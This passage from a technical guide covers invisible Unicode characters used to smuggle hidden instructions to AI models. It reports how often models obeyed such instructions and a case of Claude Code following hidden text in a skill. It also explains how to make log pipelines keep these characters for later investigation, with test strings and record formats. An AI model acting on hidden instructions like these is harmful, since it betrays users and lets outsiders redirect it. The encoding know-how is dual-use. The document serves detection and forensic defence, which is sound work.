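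Wording the hidden text as an attack lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. These figures combine both encodings and both tool settings. The models had decoded enough of the text for its wording to affect what they did, which is a good reason to treat decoding and acting as separate steps.

The automatic word matching used for grading misjudged long replies, which partly explains why accuracy on questions without hidden text ranged from 62% to 90%. The largest differences in the table are too big for these errors to explain. More basically, a reply that reported the hidden instruction and then answered the visible question would not count as compliance, even though it would prove that the model had received and decoded the text.

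With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data may explain this. Given how byte-level tokenizers work, a filter at OpenAI seems more likely to me than a tokenizer that loses the characters. A filter would also fit with *Amp Code*, a 2025 post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, which says that OpenAI removes tag characters.

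### Newer models, and what providers remove

By the summer of 2026, some models followed instructions written in tag characters without any hint. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, wanted to help teachers detect when students paste an assignment into a chatbot. They hid an instruction in the assignment telling the model to begin its response with a reminder about academic honesty and end it with a fixed code. The table shows how models responded in their latest tests.

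| Model | Route | Response | Reached? | Decoded? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | API | Obeyed in 6 of 6 trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | Obeyed in 6 of 6 trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | API | Obeyed in 6 of 6 trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chat product | Warned the user and summarised the hidden text | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Chat product | Did not respond to the hidden text | Unknown | Unknown | No |

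The finding that models almost never obey without hints clearly doesn't hold for every model and every kind of instruction. But these results don't show that newer models obey more readily than the ones Graves tested. Graves included no Gemini or Grok models. The hidden instruction in Graves also contradicted the visible question, whereas here a model could add a reminder and a code and still complete the assignment.

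Aiersilan and colleagues also added visible sentences that told the model to ignore any instructions in the pasted text, or to treat that text only as data. Obedience to the hidden instructions then fell to at most one trial per model for each wording. The hidden characters almost certainly still reached the model, because neither they nor the route had changed. The same model can therefore obey a hidden instruction in one request and reply normally in another because of a visible sentence elsewhere in the request.

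This makes many reports about filtering hard to interpret. In September 2025 the security company FireTail tested several chat products, and Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove tag characters while Gemini did not. However, the Claude models that Graves tested through the API decoded them. The Claude product may have had a filter that the API lacked, or the model may have received the characters and not acted on them. In a later test with variation selectors, FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reported success on Gemini and Grok but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's model. Here too, the characters may have been removed, or they may have reached the models and had no effect.

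The evidence that OpenAI filters invisible characters comes from outside tests, not from a published list of removed characters. The filter may also be narrow, since Li and colleagues found that the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter the invisible characters in the researchers' marks. Google's position is clearer. According to Aiersilan and colleagues, the company doesn't consider the issue a security problem and has no plans to remove tag characters for Gemini.

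A company's products can also differ from one another and change within days. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Claude Code followed hidden instructions in a skill, a file that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task. When the blog's author repeated the demonstration on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. The web product claude.ai had no such protection for skills when the author checked it at about the same time.

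Similar doubts apply to open models that somebody else runs. Aiersilan and colleagues conclude that tag characters "do not survive tokenization" in Llama 3 and some Mistral models, because those models never produced the code. For Llama 3 this is probably wrong, since its tokenizer works on bytes. The researchers used outside hosting services, where a filter could have removed the characters. The models may also have received the characters but been unable to read them.

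### What a customer can find out, and what only the host can see

A customer of a hosted model can save the request body and the reply, but normally can't see the provider's filter, any instructions the provider adds, the completed template or the token sequence. Running an open copy of the tokenizer shows which tokens the text would produce if nothing else changed it, but doesn't prove that the text reached the model unchanged.

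A company that runs the model on its own machines can save the text after the template is applied and the token numbers that go into the model. It should take both from the serving software, because a separate script may use a different template or tokenizer version. If the four token numbers for TAG SPACE appear in the right place, the character reached the model.

| Question | Hosted model | Self-hosted model |
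|---|---|---|
| Did the characters reach the model? | It repeats a random hidden word that it could not have guessed; a higher token count is weaker evidence | The saved token sequence contains them |
| Could the model decode them? | It repeats the hidden word when asked, tested with and without hints and tools | The same test |
| Did it act on them? | The reply or tool record shows something that only the hidden text requested | The same evidence |

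For the hidden-word test, a team can use garak, an open-source tool for testing language models that includes probes with invisible characters. According to its documentation, only some models will decode them. If a model repeats the hidden word, the characters reached it. If it doesn't, the characters may have been removed first, or the model may have failed to decode them or decoded them without reporting the word.

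The token count can help with hosted models, because providers charge by the token and usually report how many each request used. A customer can run a simple test that hides no message:

1. Send a short, harmless question through the API in a new conversation, and note the reported number of input tokens.
2. Send the same question with 100 copies of TAG SPACE at the end, and note the number again.
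3. Repeat both requests a few times, since a provider may add text of varying length.

With GPT-4's tokenizer, 100 TAG SPACE characters should add about 400 tokens. A rise of that size suggests that the characters reached the software that counts tokens. If the count stays the same, a filter probably removed them first. Neither result is conclusive, because a provider could count tokens before filtering or use a tokenizer that cleans the text. The result applies only to TAG SPACE in the product tested, so a team needs to repeat the test with zero-width characters and variation selectors, and in each product it uses.

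A saved token sequence shows only whether the invisible characters reached the model. To judge whether the model decoded them and acted on them, even a company with its own copy of the model has to rely on the model's behavior. If the assistant forwards the phishing message to an outside address that appears only in invisible characters, the model almost certainly received, decoded and acted on them. But if the assistant only writes a poor summary, the hidden text may not be the cause. Replaying the request without those characters is a way to test that.

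## Testing whether the log keeps the characters that arrived

To replay a request without its invisible characters, an investigator needs a record that still contains them. Many logs don't provide one, because an event usually passes through several programs (the log pipeline) before anyone reads it, and each program can change the text.

Suppose the company's mail assistant logs the text it extracted from the phishing message, including the "funding" with TAG SPACE after "fun". The application passes the text to a logging library, which packs it into JSON. A collector receives the event over the network and stores it in a database. A search engine indexes it, and the investigator reads it in a browser. Along the way, the altered word can turn into any of these:

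| Change | What the log then holds | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| JSON escaping | `fun\udb40\udc20ding` | Yes |
| JSON escaping, twice | `fun\\udb40\\udc20ding` | Yes, by decoding twice |
| Conversion to ASCII with a substitute | `fun?ding` | No |
| Conversion to ASCII that skips what doesn't fit | `funding` | No, and there is no trace of the loss |
| Faulty escaping that drops the first digit of E0020 | `fun ding` | No |
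| A cut after five bytes, then decoding | `fun` and U+FFFD | No |

A change is lossless if different texts always give different results, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. Replacing a character with a question mark, as in `fun?ding`, is lossy because the sender could have typed a question mark there.

### What the application passes to the logger

A pipeline can only keep what it receives. *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, an AI-assisted security blog post on trackr.live, points out that the prompt field in an application's log may hold text that the application had already cleaned. If the application instead logs the text before cleaning it, the record contains a TAG SPACE that the model never received.

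The post recommends looking for hidden characters in the raw traffic at a proxy, a program that sits between the application and the model service. A proxy is a good place to see the request body, but it can't show anything the application already removed while extracting the text. A developer therefore has to find the line of code that writes the log entry and check which clean-up steps run before it.

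### JSON escapes and how to read them

JSON software can write TAG SPACE either as the character's four UTF-8 bytes or as an escape, a sequence of ASCII characters that stands for it. The JSON standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows an escape for any character and requires one only for the quotation mark, the backslash and the control characters U+0000 to U+001F.

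A JSON `\u` escape has four hexadecimal digits, but the code point for TAG SPACE, U+E0020, has five. To escape a code point above U+FFFF, JSON uses two `\u` escapes, one for each of the character's two UTF-16 units, which are called a surrogate pair. TAG SPACE becomes `\udb40\udc20`.

An investigator who finds this pair in a log can calculate the code point from it. In hexadecimal, subtracting D800 from the first unit and DC00 from the second leaves 340 and 20, and 10000 + (340 × 400) + 20 is E0020. UnicodeFYI's *How to Handle Unicode in APIs and JSON* works through the same formula for the snake emoji.

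A single setting may determine whether a log contains escaped or unescaped characters. Python's JSON library escapes all non-ASCII characters by default, according to its manual page, *json*. A developer might turn this off with `ensure_ascii=False` so that colleagues can read Persian or Japanese messages in the log, and TAG SPACE then goes into the file as the bytes F3 A0 80 A0. Both forms are valid JSON and represent the same text, but a search written for one will miss the other.

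Double escaping happens when software puts already encoded JSON inside another JSON document as a string. The second encoder escapes each backslash, so the log contains `\\udb40\\udc20`. Decoding twice recovers TAG SPACE only if the software encoded twice. If somebody typed the twelve visible characters `\udb40\udc20` into an email, a single encoding would leave the same text in the log. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns against decoding the same input twice, because this can create dangerous characters after the checks have run. An investigator should therefore find out how many times the pipeline encodes, and decode that many times.

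Faulty software has also damaged such characters. Panteleev (2017) showed in *std.json encodes non-BMP characters incorrectly with JSONOptions.escapeNonAsciiChars* that the programming language D's JSON library wrote the musical G clef, U+1D11E, as `\uD11E`, dropping the first digit. The same fault would turn U+E0020 into `\u0020`, an ordinary space, and a hidden sentence in tag characters into visible text, because the last four digits of each tag character's code are the code of the letter it mirrors. An investigator would then see a readable instruction in the log and might wrongly conclude that the employee who approved the message had seen it too.

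MongoDB's *UnmarshalExtJSON doesn't handle escaped surrogate pairs* describes an error in reading text. One of MongoDB's database drivers converted each half of a pair separately, so it didn't recover the original character. The developers of both programs have fixed these faults, but a company may still run an old version.

### Conversions and cuts on the way to storage

A receiver recovers the right characters from an event's bytes only if it decodes them with the right encoding. The JSON standard requires UTF-8 for JSON exchanged between systems that aren't part of one closed environment. For other log formats, MITRE advises developers to specify the encoding, because a program may otherwise use the wrong one.

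When an encoding can't represent a character, the result depends on an error setting, and Python's *codecs* manual page lists the choices. If a program converts the altered word to ASCII, "replace" gives `fun?ding` and "ignore" gives `funding`, with no warning. "Backslashreplace" gives `fun\U000e0020ding`, which keeps the code point. This is still not strictly lossless, because the setting leaves existing backslashes alone. A message in which somebody had typed the ten characters `\U000e0020` would produce the same entry.

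During decoding, "replace" turns invalid bytes into U+FFFD, so the log shows that something was wrong but not which bytes were there. U+FFFD can also be part of the original message, if an earlier program put it there.

Length limits also cause invalid bytes. The altered word takes 11 bytes in UTF-8, and a five-byte limit leaves "fun" and the first half of TAG SPACE. A program that stops after four UTF-16 units leaves "fun" and a lone `\udb40`. Bray notes that libraries have cut surrogate pairs this way, and that software behaves unpredictably when it receives half a pair. Programs may compute different lengths for the same string, or crash. Python's JSON library accepts lone halves and writes them out again, so the damaged text can pass through many programs before one fails.

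Long requests matter more in practice than split characters. A request body that includes a retrieved document can be far longer than the events a company designed its log to hold, and a length limit removes everything after the cutoff, both visible and invisible characters. Rsyslog, a common open-source log collector on Linux, also lets administrators write templates that keep only part of a message, selected by character position.

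Escaping reduces the number of characters that fit within a byte limit. A 255-byte field holds 255 ordinary letters or 63 tag characters in UTF-8. If the JSON encoder has escaped the tag characters, each takes 12 bytes and only 21 fit. The log might therefore keep all the visible text of a message but lose most of a hidden sentence that follows it.

### Log injection: neutralize control characters without deleting them

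Collectors often change control characters on purpose. According to rsyslog's manual, the program by default replaces each one with a three-digit octal (base 8) number as soon as a message arrives, so the old "bell" code becomes `\007`. The manual warns that this destroys any digital signature inside the message and "most probably destroys non-western character sets". TAG SPACE is not a control character, but its third byte, 80, is one in some older encodings that use one byte per character, so TAG SPACE is worth testing on a real installation.

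Such settings are partly meant to prevent log injection, also called log forging, in which outside text creates false entries. The Open Source Security Foundation's Python guide gives the example of an application that logs failed logins. Somebody enters a user name that contains a line break followed by text in the format of a log entry, and the log then appears to show two failures, the second for "administrator". Other control characters can interfere with the terminal used to read the log.

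Deleting every non-printable character from an AI system's inputs before logging them would delete the evidence. A developer may nevertheless take the usual advice to sanitize untrusted text before logging it to mean this. *C9*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends "input escaping instead of dropping data", since an investigator may need the dropped data later. *Security logs are protected*, an older OWASP requirement, likewise calls for developers to encode non-printable symbols and field separators.

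An escaped line break can't start a new log entry, and an investigator can still turn it back into a line break. JSON requires escapes for every control character below U+0020, which prevents anyone from forging entries with line breaks and needs no extra code. But it doesn't require them for direction controls, which can rearrange a log entry on the screen, or for the control characters from U+0080 to U+009F. An encoder that escapes all non-ASCII characters escapes these too.

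OpenSSF's fix rejects the strange user name and logs it with Python's `%r` format, which writes the line break as `\n`. This is a good pattern for a short field, but it leaves some invisible characters invisible in the log, because `%r` escapes only characters that Python classifies as non-printable. It escapes TAG SPACE but not variation selectors, which count as printable because they are combining marks. The `%a` format escapes everything outside ASCII. Both formats also double existing backslashes, so the original text can be recovered.

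The logging framework should do the escaping, because the right escapes depend on the storage format. Adam Walczak argued this on the website of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), in a comment on SEI's rule about log injection. Leaving escaping to the framework also avoids double escapes. If application developers escape text by hand before they log it, the framework escapes it again, and nobody can count the double escapes later.

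### Databases that can't hold TAG SPACE

A database column's character set limits which characters it can store. MySQL's *The utf8mb3 Character Set (3-Byte UTF-8 Unicode Encoding)* describes a set that allows at most three bytes per character, so it cannot store anything above U+FFFF, including TAG SPACE, which needs four bytes. Older versions of MySQL call this set "utf8", which can mislead. The manual describes utf8mb3 as deprecated and recommends the four-byte utf8mb4 for all new applications, but MySQL supports utf8mb3 throughout versions 8.0 and 8.4, so older log tables may well still use it.

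According to MySQL's documentation, utf8mb3 "cannot store the character at all" if the character is above U+FFFF. Depending on the server's settings, the database may reject the whole entry, replace the character, or cut the text short. If it rejects the entry and the logging software doesn't handle the error, a single TAG SPACE in an email could keep the entire event out of the log.

Some invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and direction controls, survive the limit because each fits into three bytes or fewer. A team that tests its log only with a zero-width space would not notice if the database lost every tag character.

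Converting the column to utf8mb4 later doesn't restore the missing characters, because the old rows don't contain them. According to MySQL's manual, every replica, a second server that keeps a copy of the data, must also support the larger character set. Investigators often work on a replica to avoid slowing down the main system, so they could miss a character that the main server has.

A three-byte column that stores the JSON as plain text keeps all of `fun\udb40\udc20ding`, because the escaped string is pure ASCII. If a team can't convert an old table soon, turning on full escaping in the logging library may be the quickest fix.

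### Searching, and what an empty result means

A search engine usually prepares text before indexing it. Elastic's *ICU normalization token filter* describes an optional filter for Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. By default, the filter uses `nfkc_cf`, the comparison form described earlier, which removes default ignorable characters. A search for "funding" therefore finds both the plain word and the altered one. This helps with finding phishing mail, but a search for TAG SPACE itself finds nothing because the index doesn't contain that character.

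A character missing from the index may still be in the record, because Elasticsearch normally stores the submitted document separately. The investigator can fetch the documents by date or by an ordinary word and scan them for the character with a separate program.

A scan has to match the form in which the log stores the character:

| Stored form | Pattern | Code points it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | The bytes F3 A0 | U+E0000–U+E0FFF |
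| JSON escape | `\udb40` | U+E0000–U+E03FF |
| JSON escape, twice | `\\udb40` | U+E0000–U+E03FF |
| Python escape | `\U000e0` | U+E0000–U+E0FFF |

The first pattern is especially useful because, in valid UTF-8, the bytes F3 A0 begin every code point in the largest default ignorable range, including unassigned ones, and no others. All four patterns also match the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. None matches a zero-width space, which needs its own patterns, E2 80 8B and `\u200b`. JSON permits both upper-case and lower-case hexadecimal digits, so a scan for escapes should ignore case.

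For a search limited to tag characters, trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature* gives the range `\uDB40\uDC00` to `\uDB40\uDC7F`. According to the post, an empty result may mean that nobody sent any tag characters or that the pipeline removed them, and the result alone can't show which. A third possibility is that the log contains the characters in a form the pattern doesn't match.

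The danger grows with time because a detection rule for tag characters should rarely find anything in ordinary company text, so months without a match seem normal even if the rule has stopped working. The trackr.live post describes how a configuration change could start dropping the bytes without anybody noticing. Turning off `ensure_ascii` would also silently break a rule that searches for escapes, although the log would still contain every character.

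### What the log viewer shows

Even if every earlier stage has kept TAG SPACE, the investigator may see an ordinary "funding". A browser-based log viewer normally decodes the JSON and passes the text to the browser, which draws nothing for the character. A view of the raw event may show the character as visible text, `\udb40\udc20`. However, some viewers rebuild the "raw" event from decoded data, so it may not match the stored event.

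Even if the text copied out of the viewer is a plain "funding", the log may still contain TAG SPACE, because copying can drop characters, as it did in some of the PDF viewers. To find out, the investigator has to export the record from storage and examine its bytes.

### A test of the whole pipeline

The test string for display programs leaves out several kinds of character that logs handle differently. This longer string has 53 bytes and contains no message:

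```
python3 -c 'open("log-test.txt","wb").write("A\u00adB\u200bC\u200dD\u2066E\u2069F\ufe0fG\U000e0020H\U000e0080I\U000e0100J\u0001K\nL\u00a0M\\u0041N".encode("utf-8"))'
```

A hex dump should show:

```
41 c2 ad 42 e2 80 8b 43 e2 80 8d 44 e2 81 a6 45
e2 81 a9 46 ef b8 8f 47 f3 a0 80 a0 48 f3 a0 82
80 49 f3 a0 84 80 4a 01 4b 0a 4c c2 a0 4d 5c 75
30 30 34 31 4e
```

NFKC normalization turns the no-break space between L and M into an ordinary space. An extra round of decoding turns the six visible characters `\u0041` between M and N into the letter "A". U+E0080, between H and I, is unassigned, so it shows whether a filter removes the whole default ignorable range or only the characters on its list.

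1. Send the string through every route by which text reaches the model: typed messages, emails, uploaded documents, fetched web pages and the output of tools. Put a different plain label before it each time, such as LOGTEST-EMAIL. Testing only the chat box would miss the routes by which outsiders' text usually arrives.
2. Find each record by searching for its label, which survives even if the invisible characters don't.
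3. Export the record from the database or through the log system's programming interface. Don't copy it from the screen.
4. Compare the bytes. For an event in JSON whose text is in a field called "text", this script is enough:

```
import json
sent = open("log-test.txt", "rb").read()
text = json.load(open("export.json", "rb"))["text"]
print(sent in text.encode("utf-8", "surrogatepass"))
print(ascii(text))
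```

5. If the script prints "True", all 53 bytes came back in order. If it prints "False", look at the last line of output, which shows every non-ASCII character as an escape, and note what is missing. Then examine the copies at earlier stages, beginning with the application's own log file, until the first difference appears. Some changes happen before the log: a mail server, for instance, may turn the line break into two characters.
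6. Repeat the test with harmless filler before the string, as long as the largest input that the system accepts.
7. Upload a small text file with an invalid byte, made with `printf 'A\377B' > invalid.txt`. If the record contains "A", U+FFFD and "B", the log can't serve as an exact copy of damaged files.
8. Run the team's usual search or detection rule for hidden characters and check that it finds the test records.

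The following results are invented examples for a pipeline whose JSON encoder leaves non-ASCII characters unchanged and whose database uses the three-byte character set.

| Character | Application's log file | After the collector | Database export | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft hyphen, zero-width space, zero-width joiner | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nothing visible |
| Direction controls | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nothing visible |
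| Variation selector U+FE0F | Kept | Kept | Kept | Nothing visible |
| TAG SPACE | Kept | Kept | **?** | ? |
| Unassigned U+E0080 | Kept | Kept | **?** | ? |
| Variation selector U+E0100 | Kept | Kept | **?** | ? |
| Control character U+0001 | `\u0001` | `\u0001` | `\u0001` | Nothing visible |
| Line break | `\n` | `\n` | `\n` | New line |
| No-break space | Kept | Kept | Kept | Looks like a space |
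| Typed `\u0041` | `\\u0041` | `\\u0041` | `\\u0041` | `\u0041` |

In this example, the collector replaces no control characters because the JSON encoder has already escaped them. The first losses occur in the database and affect only the three characters above U+FFFF. The team should convert the column to utf8mb4 and, until then, turn on full escaping.

The team should repeat the test after every change to the logging library, collector, database or index, and whenever the system gets a new source of text. A scheduled job can send the string every night and raise an alarm if the exported record differs. The team should keep the dated results, including failures. If an investigator searches the March logs and finds no tag characters, a successful test from March is evidence that the logs would have kept any that arrived.

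## Deciding what to record for each model input

A log pipeline that passes this test keeps whatever the application sends it, but someone still has to decide what the application should send. The instruction "log the input" is too vague because the phishing message exists in four layers, and TAG SPACE may be in only some of them.

### Which layer answers which question

No single layer is the ground truth. The right one to save depends on what an investigator will later want to know.

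| Question | Layer to save | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sender or website send? | Source bytes | Files can be many times larger than the text in them |
| What did the company's software make of it? | Extracted text | Often a second copy of text that is also in the request |
| What did the application send to the model service? | Request body | Repeats the conversation at every turn |
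| What did the model compute on? | Token sequence | Only whoever runs the model can save it |

The source bytes are the best evidence of what an outsider supplied. To show that the sender inserted TAG SPACE, the company needs the message as it arrived, with `=F3=A0=80=A0` in it, since its own software could have added the character to any later layer. But storing an original file may mean storing malware, or hidden sheets of personal data that the model never received. For an email, the record can point to the copy on the mail server, provided the server keeps it long enough. For a web page, the company needs to save its own copy because the site may change the page before anyone looks again.

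Recording the extracted text makes it possible to tell the extractor's mistakes from those made elsewhere. It would settle the dispute over the million-dollar budget by showing whether the extractor returned 1,000 or 1,000,000. Plain text takes little space to store, and if nothing changes it before the request, the record can just give its position in the request body.

The request body contains everything the application added, including things nobody typed, such as the look-alike apostrophes in Claude Code's instructions. If a team can keep only one layer, the request body is the one to choose, since it normally includes the extracted text too. But when an application sends the provider a whole PDF, the body contains the file, and the extracted text exists only on the provider's side.

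The copy has to come from the last program that can change the request. In Python, the HTTP library httpx can save each body just before it goes to the network:

```
import hashlib, pathlib, httpx

def save(request):
    body = request.read()
    name = hashlib.sha256(body).hexdigest()
    pathlib.Path("bodies", name).write_bytes(body)

client = httpx.Client(event_hooks={"request": [save]})
```

OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries accept an httpx client made this way. If the company routes its requests through a gateway that rewrites them, the gateway has to save the copy instead.

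A company that runs its own model can save the token sequence too. Twenty kilobytes of English is roughly 5,000 tokens, which take another 20 KB at four bytes each. The token IDs can't be decoded without the vocabulary they came from, and they don't show what an outsider sent if a filter or a tokenizer changed the text first.

### Why a hosted customer usually stops at the request body

Better logging can't take a hosted customer past the request body, because the provider's filters, template and tokenizer run on somebody else's machines.

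*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes a billing audit system in which the provider signs a receipt for each call, so that a customer can check every token charge against evidence of the call. In tests with five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. The system audits only charges, but a provider could sign a hash of the token sequence in a similar way. To check the hash, the customer would need the template, the tokenizer and anything the provider had added, which the provider may not want to disclose.

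Some providers share a little more. In October 2026 Anthropic began a beta test of trace export for its API. A trace is the record of one request's path through a system, and each step in it is a span. According to Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), spans sent by the API cover tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search. The customer's own software can't observe those steps directly. The spans' shared format has fields for token counts but not for the token sequence.

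### The fields of the record

Each saved layer needs its bytes, or a pointer to them, and its own hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any number of bytes into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one byte gives a different number. A single hash for the whole record would show that something had changed but not which layer.

Base64 is the safest way to store bytes in a JSON record. It uses only ASCII letters, digits and a few symbols, so the data survives the escaping, conversion and three-byte database columns described earlier. It also adds a third to the size, so large bodies are better stored in separate files.

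**Encoding.** The record should give the encoding the source declared and, if different, the one the software used, so that an investigator can decode the bytes as the software did.

**Origin and entry path.** The origin is a sender, a web address or a tool, and the entry path is how the text came in, such as an attachment. One request may combine text from several origins, so each piece needs its own entry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording a source and a content hash for each segment of what an agent observes, along with the tool call that produced it. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording what entered the model's context, not everything the agent could have looked up. Its example records identifiers of the retrieved passages and token counts. An identifier helps only while the database still holds the same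 text, so the record also needs a hash of the passage.

The record should include the **versions** of the extractor, filter, template, tokenizer and model. For the model, it should include both the name the application requested and the version the provider reported. If a customer using a hosted model can't fill in a field, the field should contain "not available", because a blank could also mean that somebody forgot it.

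**Sampling settings and the reply.** Sampling settings, such as the temperature, control how much chance affects the model's choice of tokens. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises recording both the settings the application requested and those sent to the provider. It also says that seeds, the numbers that start a random process, don't guarantee the same result twice. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a hosted model's output varies even at temperature 0, depending on rounding and the number of requests the server processes together. Providers also change their models. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, says that "re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." The record should therefore include the reply, because running the prompt again may not reproduce it.

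The record gives the code point of each character that a filter removed and the character's position in the original, with a unit such as bytes.

If a person approved the content, the record must include the text sent to the screen, a picture of how it looked, and the program that drew it. If they listened to the content or read it in braille, the record must include the screen reader settings described earlier instead of the picture.

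### The complete record for "funding"

Suppose the company now removes tag characters from extracted text before it builds the request. To keep the record short, the message is only the one altered word. The employee approves it before the filter runs. The names and dates are invented, and H1 to H7 each stand for a 64-digit SHA-256 hash.

```
{
  "record": "mail-000417",
  "received": "2026-03-09T09:14:02Z",
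  "origin": "outside sender, message ID m-88213",
  "entry_path": "inbound email, message text",
  "source_bytes": {
    "declared_encoding": "UTF-8, quoted-printable",
    "length": 19,
    "base64": "ZnVuPUYzPUEwPTgwPUEwZGluZw==",
    "sha256": "H1"
  },
  "extracted_text": {
    "extractor": "mail-extractor 2.3.1, default settings",
    "encoding": "UTF-8",
    "original": {
      "length": 11, "base64": "ZnVu86CAoGRpbmc=", "sha256": "H2"
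    },
    "stripped": {
      "length": 7, "base64": "ZnVuZGluZw==", "sha256": "H3",
      "filter": "tag-filter 1.4",
      "removed": [{"code_point": "U+E0020", "byte_offset": 3}]
    }
  },
  "approval": {
    "by": "employee 31", "decision": "approved",
    "text_sent_to_screen": "H2",
    "screenshot": "screens/H6",
    "program": "review page 5.2, Chrome on Windows"
  },
  "request_body": {
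    "length": 68, "stored_at": "bodies/H4",
    "sha256": "H4",
    "sha256_canonical": "H5", "canonical_form": "RFC 8785"
  },
  "template": "not available: hosted model",
  "tokenizer": "not available: hosted model",
  "token_sequence": "not available: hosted model",
  "model": {"requested": "example-1", "reported": "example-1-2026-02"},
  "sampling": {
    "requested": {"temperature": 0.2}, "sent": {"temperature": 0.2}
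  },
  "response": {"stored_at": "responses/H7", "sha256": "H7"}
}
```

The file `bodies/H4` contains these 68 bytes:

```
{"model":"example-1","temperature":0.2,"input":"Summarise: funding"}
```

An investigator can follow the character through the record. It was in the message and in the extracted text, the filter removed it, and the application sent the plain word. Putting F3 A0 80 A0 back into the stripped copy after the third byte should produce text with the hash H2. If it doesn't, the filter changed something it didn't list.

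The employee approved the text with hash H2, but the application sent the text with hash H3. A program can compare the two texts and report any difference that the list of removals doesn't explain. Here the list explains the difference, which is harmless. If the sent text had contained a character missing from the approved text, nobody would have approved what the application sent.

### What a hash can prove

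If someone later produces a copy of the message, the company can hash it and compare the result with H1. A match shows, for all practical purposes, that the copy has the same bytes as the original. But nobody can calculate the message from H1, because the hash is the same length whether the message is one word or a thousand pages.

An investigator can sometimes recover the original text from its hash by guessing. If a log has kept only the plain "funding" and the hash of the original text, an investigator who suspects one invisible character can try each of the roughly 4,200 default ignorable code points in each of the eight possible positions. A laptop can hash the resulting 33,000 or so strings in a moment. But a hidden sentence of 50 tag characters, each of which could mirror any of 95 ASCII characters, has 95⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁹⁹, which is too many to try.

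*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging hashes of a tool's parameters and outputs instead of the raw content, to hold less personal data while keeping the system auditable. This works when someone else still has the content and an auditor only needs to confirm it. It is a bad choice for invisible characters, because forwarded or pasted copies may have lost them, and a log of the raw text may have been the only record of them. Hashes also protect short entries poorly. Anyone with access to the log can test whether a field contained a particular phone number, just as the investigator tested "funding".

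### Why parsed JSON needs a canonical form

Software can hash a request body directly if it has the bytes. Many logging tools have only the parsed values, and to hash those they must write them out as JSON again. There are many correct ways to do that. With default settings, Python and JavaScript write the altered word differently:

| Software | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Python, `json.dumps` | `{"text": "fun\udb40\udc20ding"}` | 31 bytes |
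| JavaScript, `JSON.stringify` | `{"text":"funding"}`, with TAG SPACE unescaped after "fun" | 22 bytes |

Both parse to the same value, but their hashes differ, and an investigator might conclude that somebody had altered the text.

The *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* solves this by fixing one way to write each value. It removes optional spaces, sorts the field names, and writes numbers and strings by fixed rules. Both versions in the table become the same 22 bytes. The plain word still gets a different hash, because the scheme does not normalize Unicode characters. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman explain that programs can still exchange the data in its original form and hash the canonical version at each end. In an early draft, Rundgren mentions another solution, which is to put the original bytes into a fixed encoding such as a variant of Base64.

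The record should include both hashes. If only the canonical hashes of two copies match, some program has rewritten the JSON without changing its content. If neither matches, the content has probably changed. The canonical hash can't replace the hash of the bytes, since it hides differences in escaping that may matter in an investigation. Software that follows the scheme must also stop with an error if the text contains half a surrogate pair, so some damaged texts have no canonical hash. The record should also name the scheme, because developers often make their own canonical form by sorting the fields in Python, which gives a different hash if the text contains non-ASCII characters.

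"Normalize" is a risky word here because it can mean different things. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that normalizes each request, hashes it, and stores the model's response under that hash. On replay, the system returns the stored response for any request with the same hash. This is sensible if normalizing means putting the JSON into a standard layout. But if a developer applied toNFKC_CaseFold instead, both versions of "funding" would get the same hash, and a replay of one could return the response to the other.

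### How much storage it takes

One million daily requests of 20 KB each add up to 20 GB a day, or 7.3 TB a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's requests would cost about $146 a month. Encoding them in Base64 would raise the daily total to almost 27 GB.

The fields other than the text add little storage or time. *CascadeLedger* (2026) measured a recorder that adds 1,168 bytes and a median of 0.24 milliseconds to each request, not counting text already in the system's cache. For a million requests, this is about 1.2 GB, or 6% on top of the 20 GB. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a figure of 512 bytes per event, or about half a megabyte for an agent run with a thousand recorded steps.

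Long conversations are the real expense, because an application usually sends the whole history again with every turn. Take a session of 50 turns, each adding 2 KB:

- The first request is 2 KB, the second 4 KB and the last 100 KB. Stored whole, they take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2 × 1,275 = 2,550 KB.
- If the company stores each 2 KB piece once and refers to it afterwards, the text takes 2 × 50 = 100 KB.

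For a session of *n* turns, storing the full input for every request takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much space as storing each piece of text once. For the 50 turns here, that is 25.5 times as much. A million requests a day from sessions like this one would make up 20,000 sessions, and recording them would take 51 GB a day with full inputs or 2 GB with each piece stored once.

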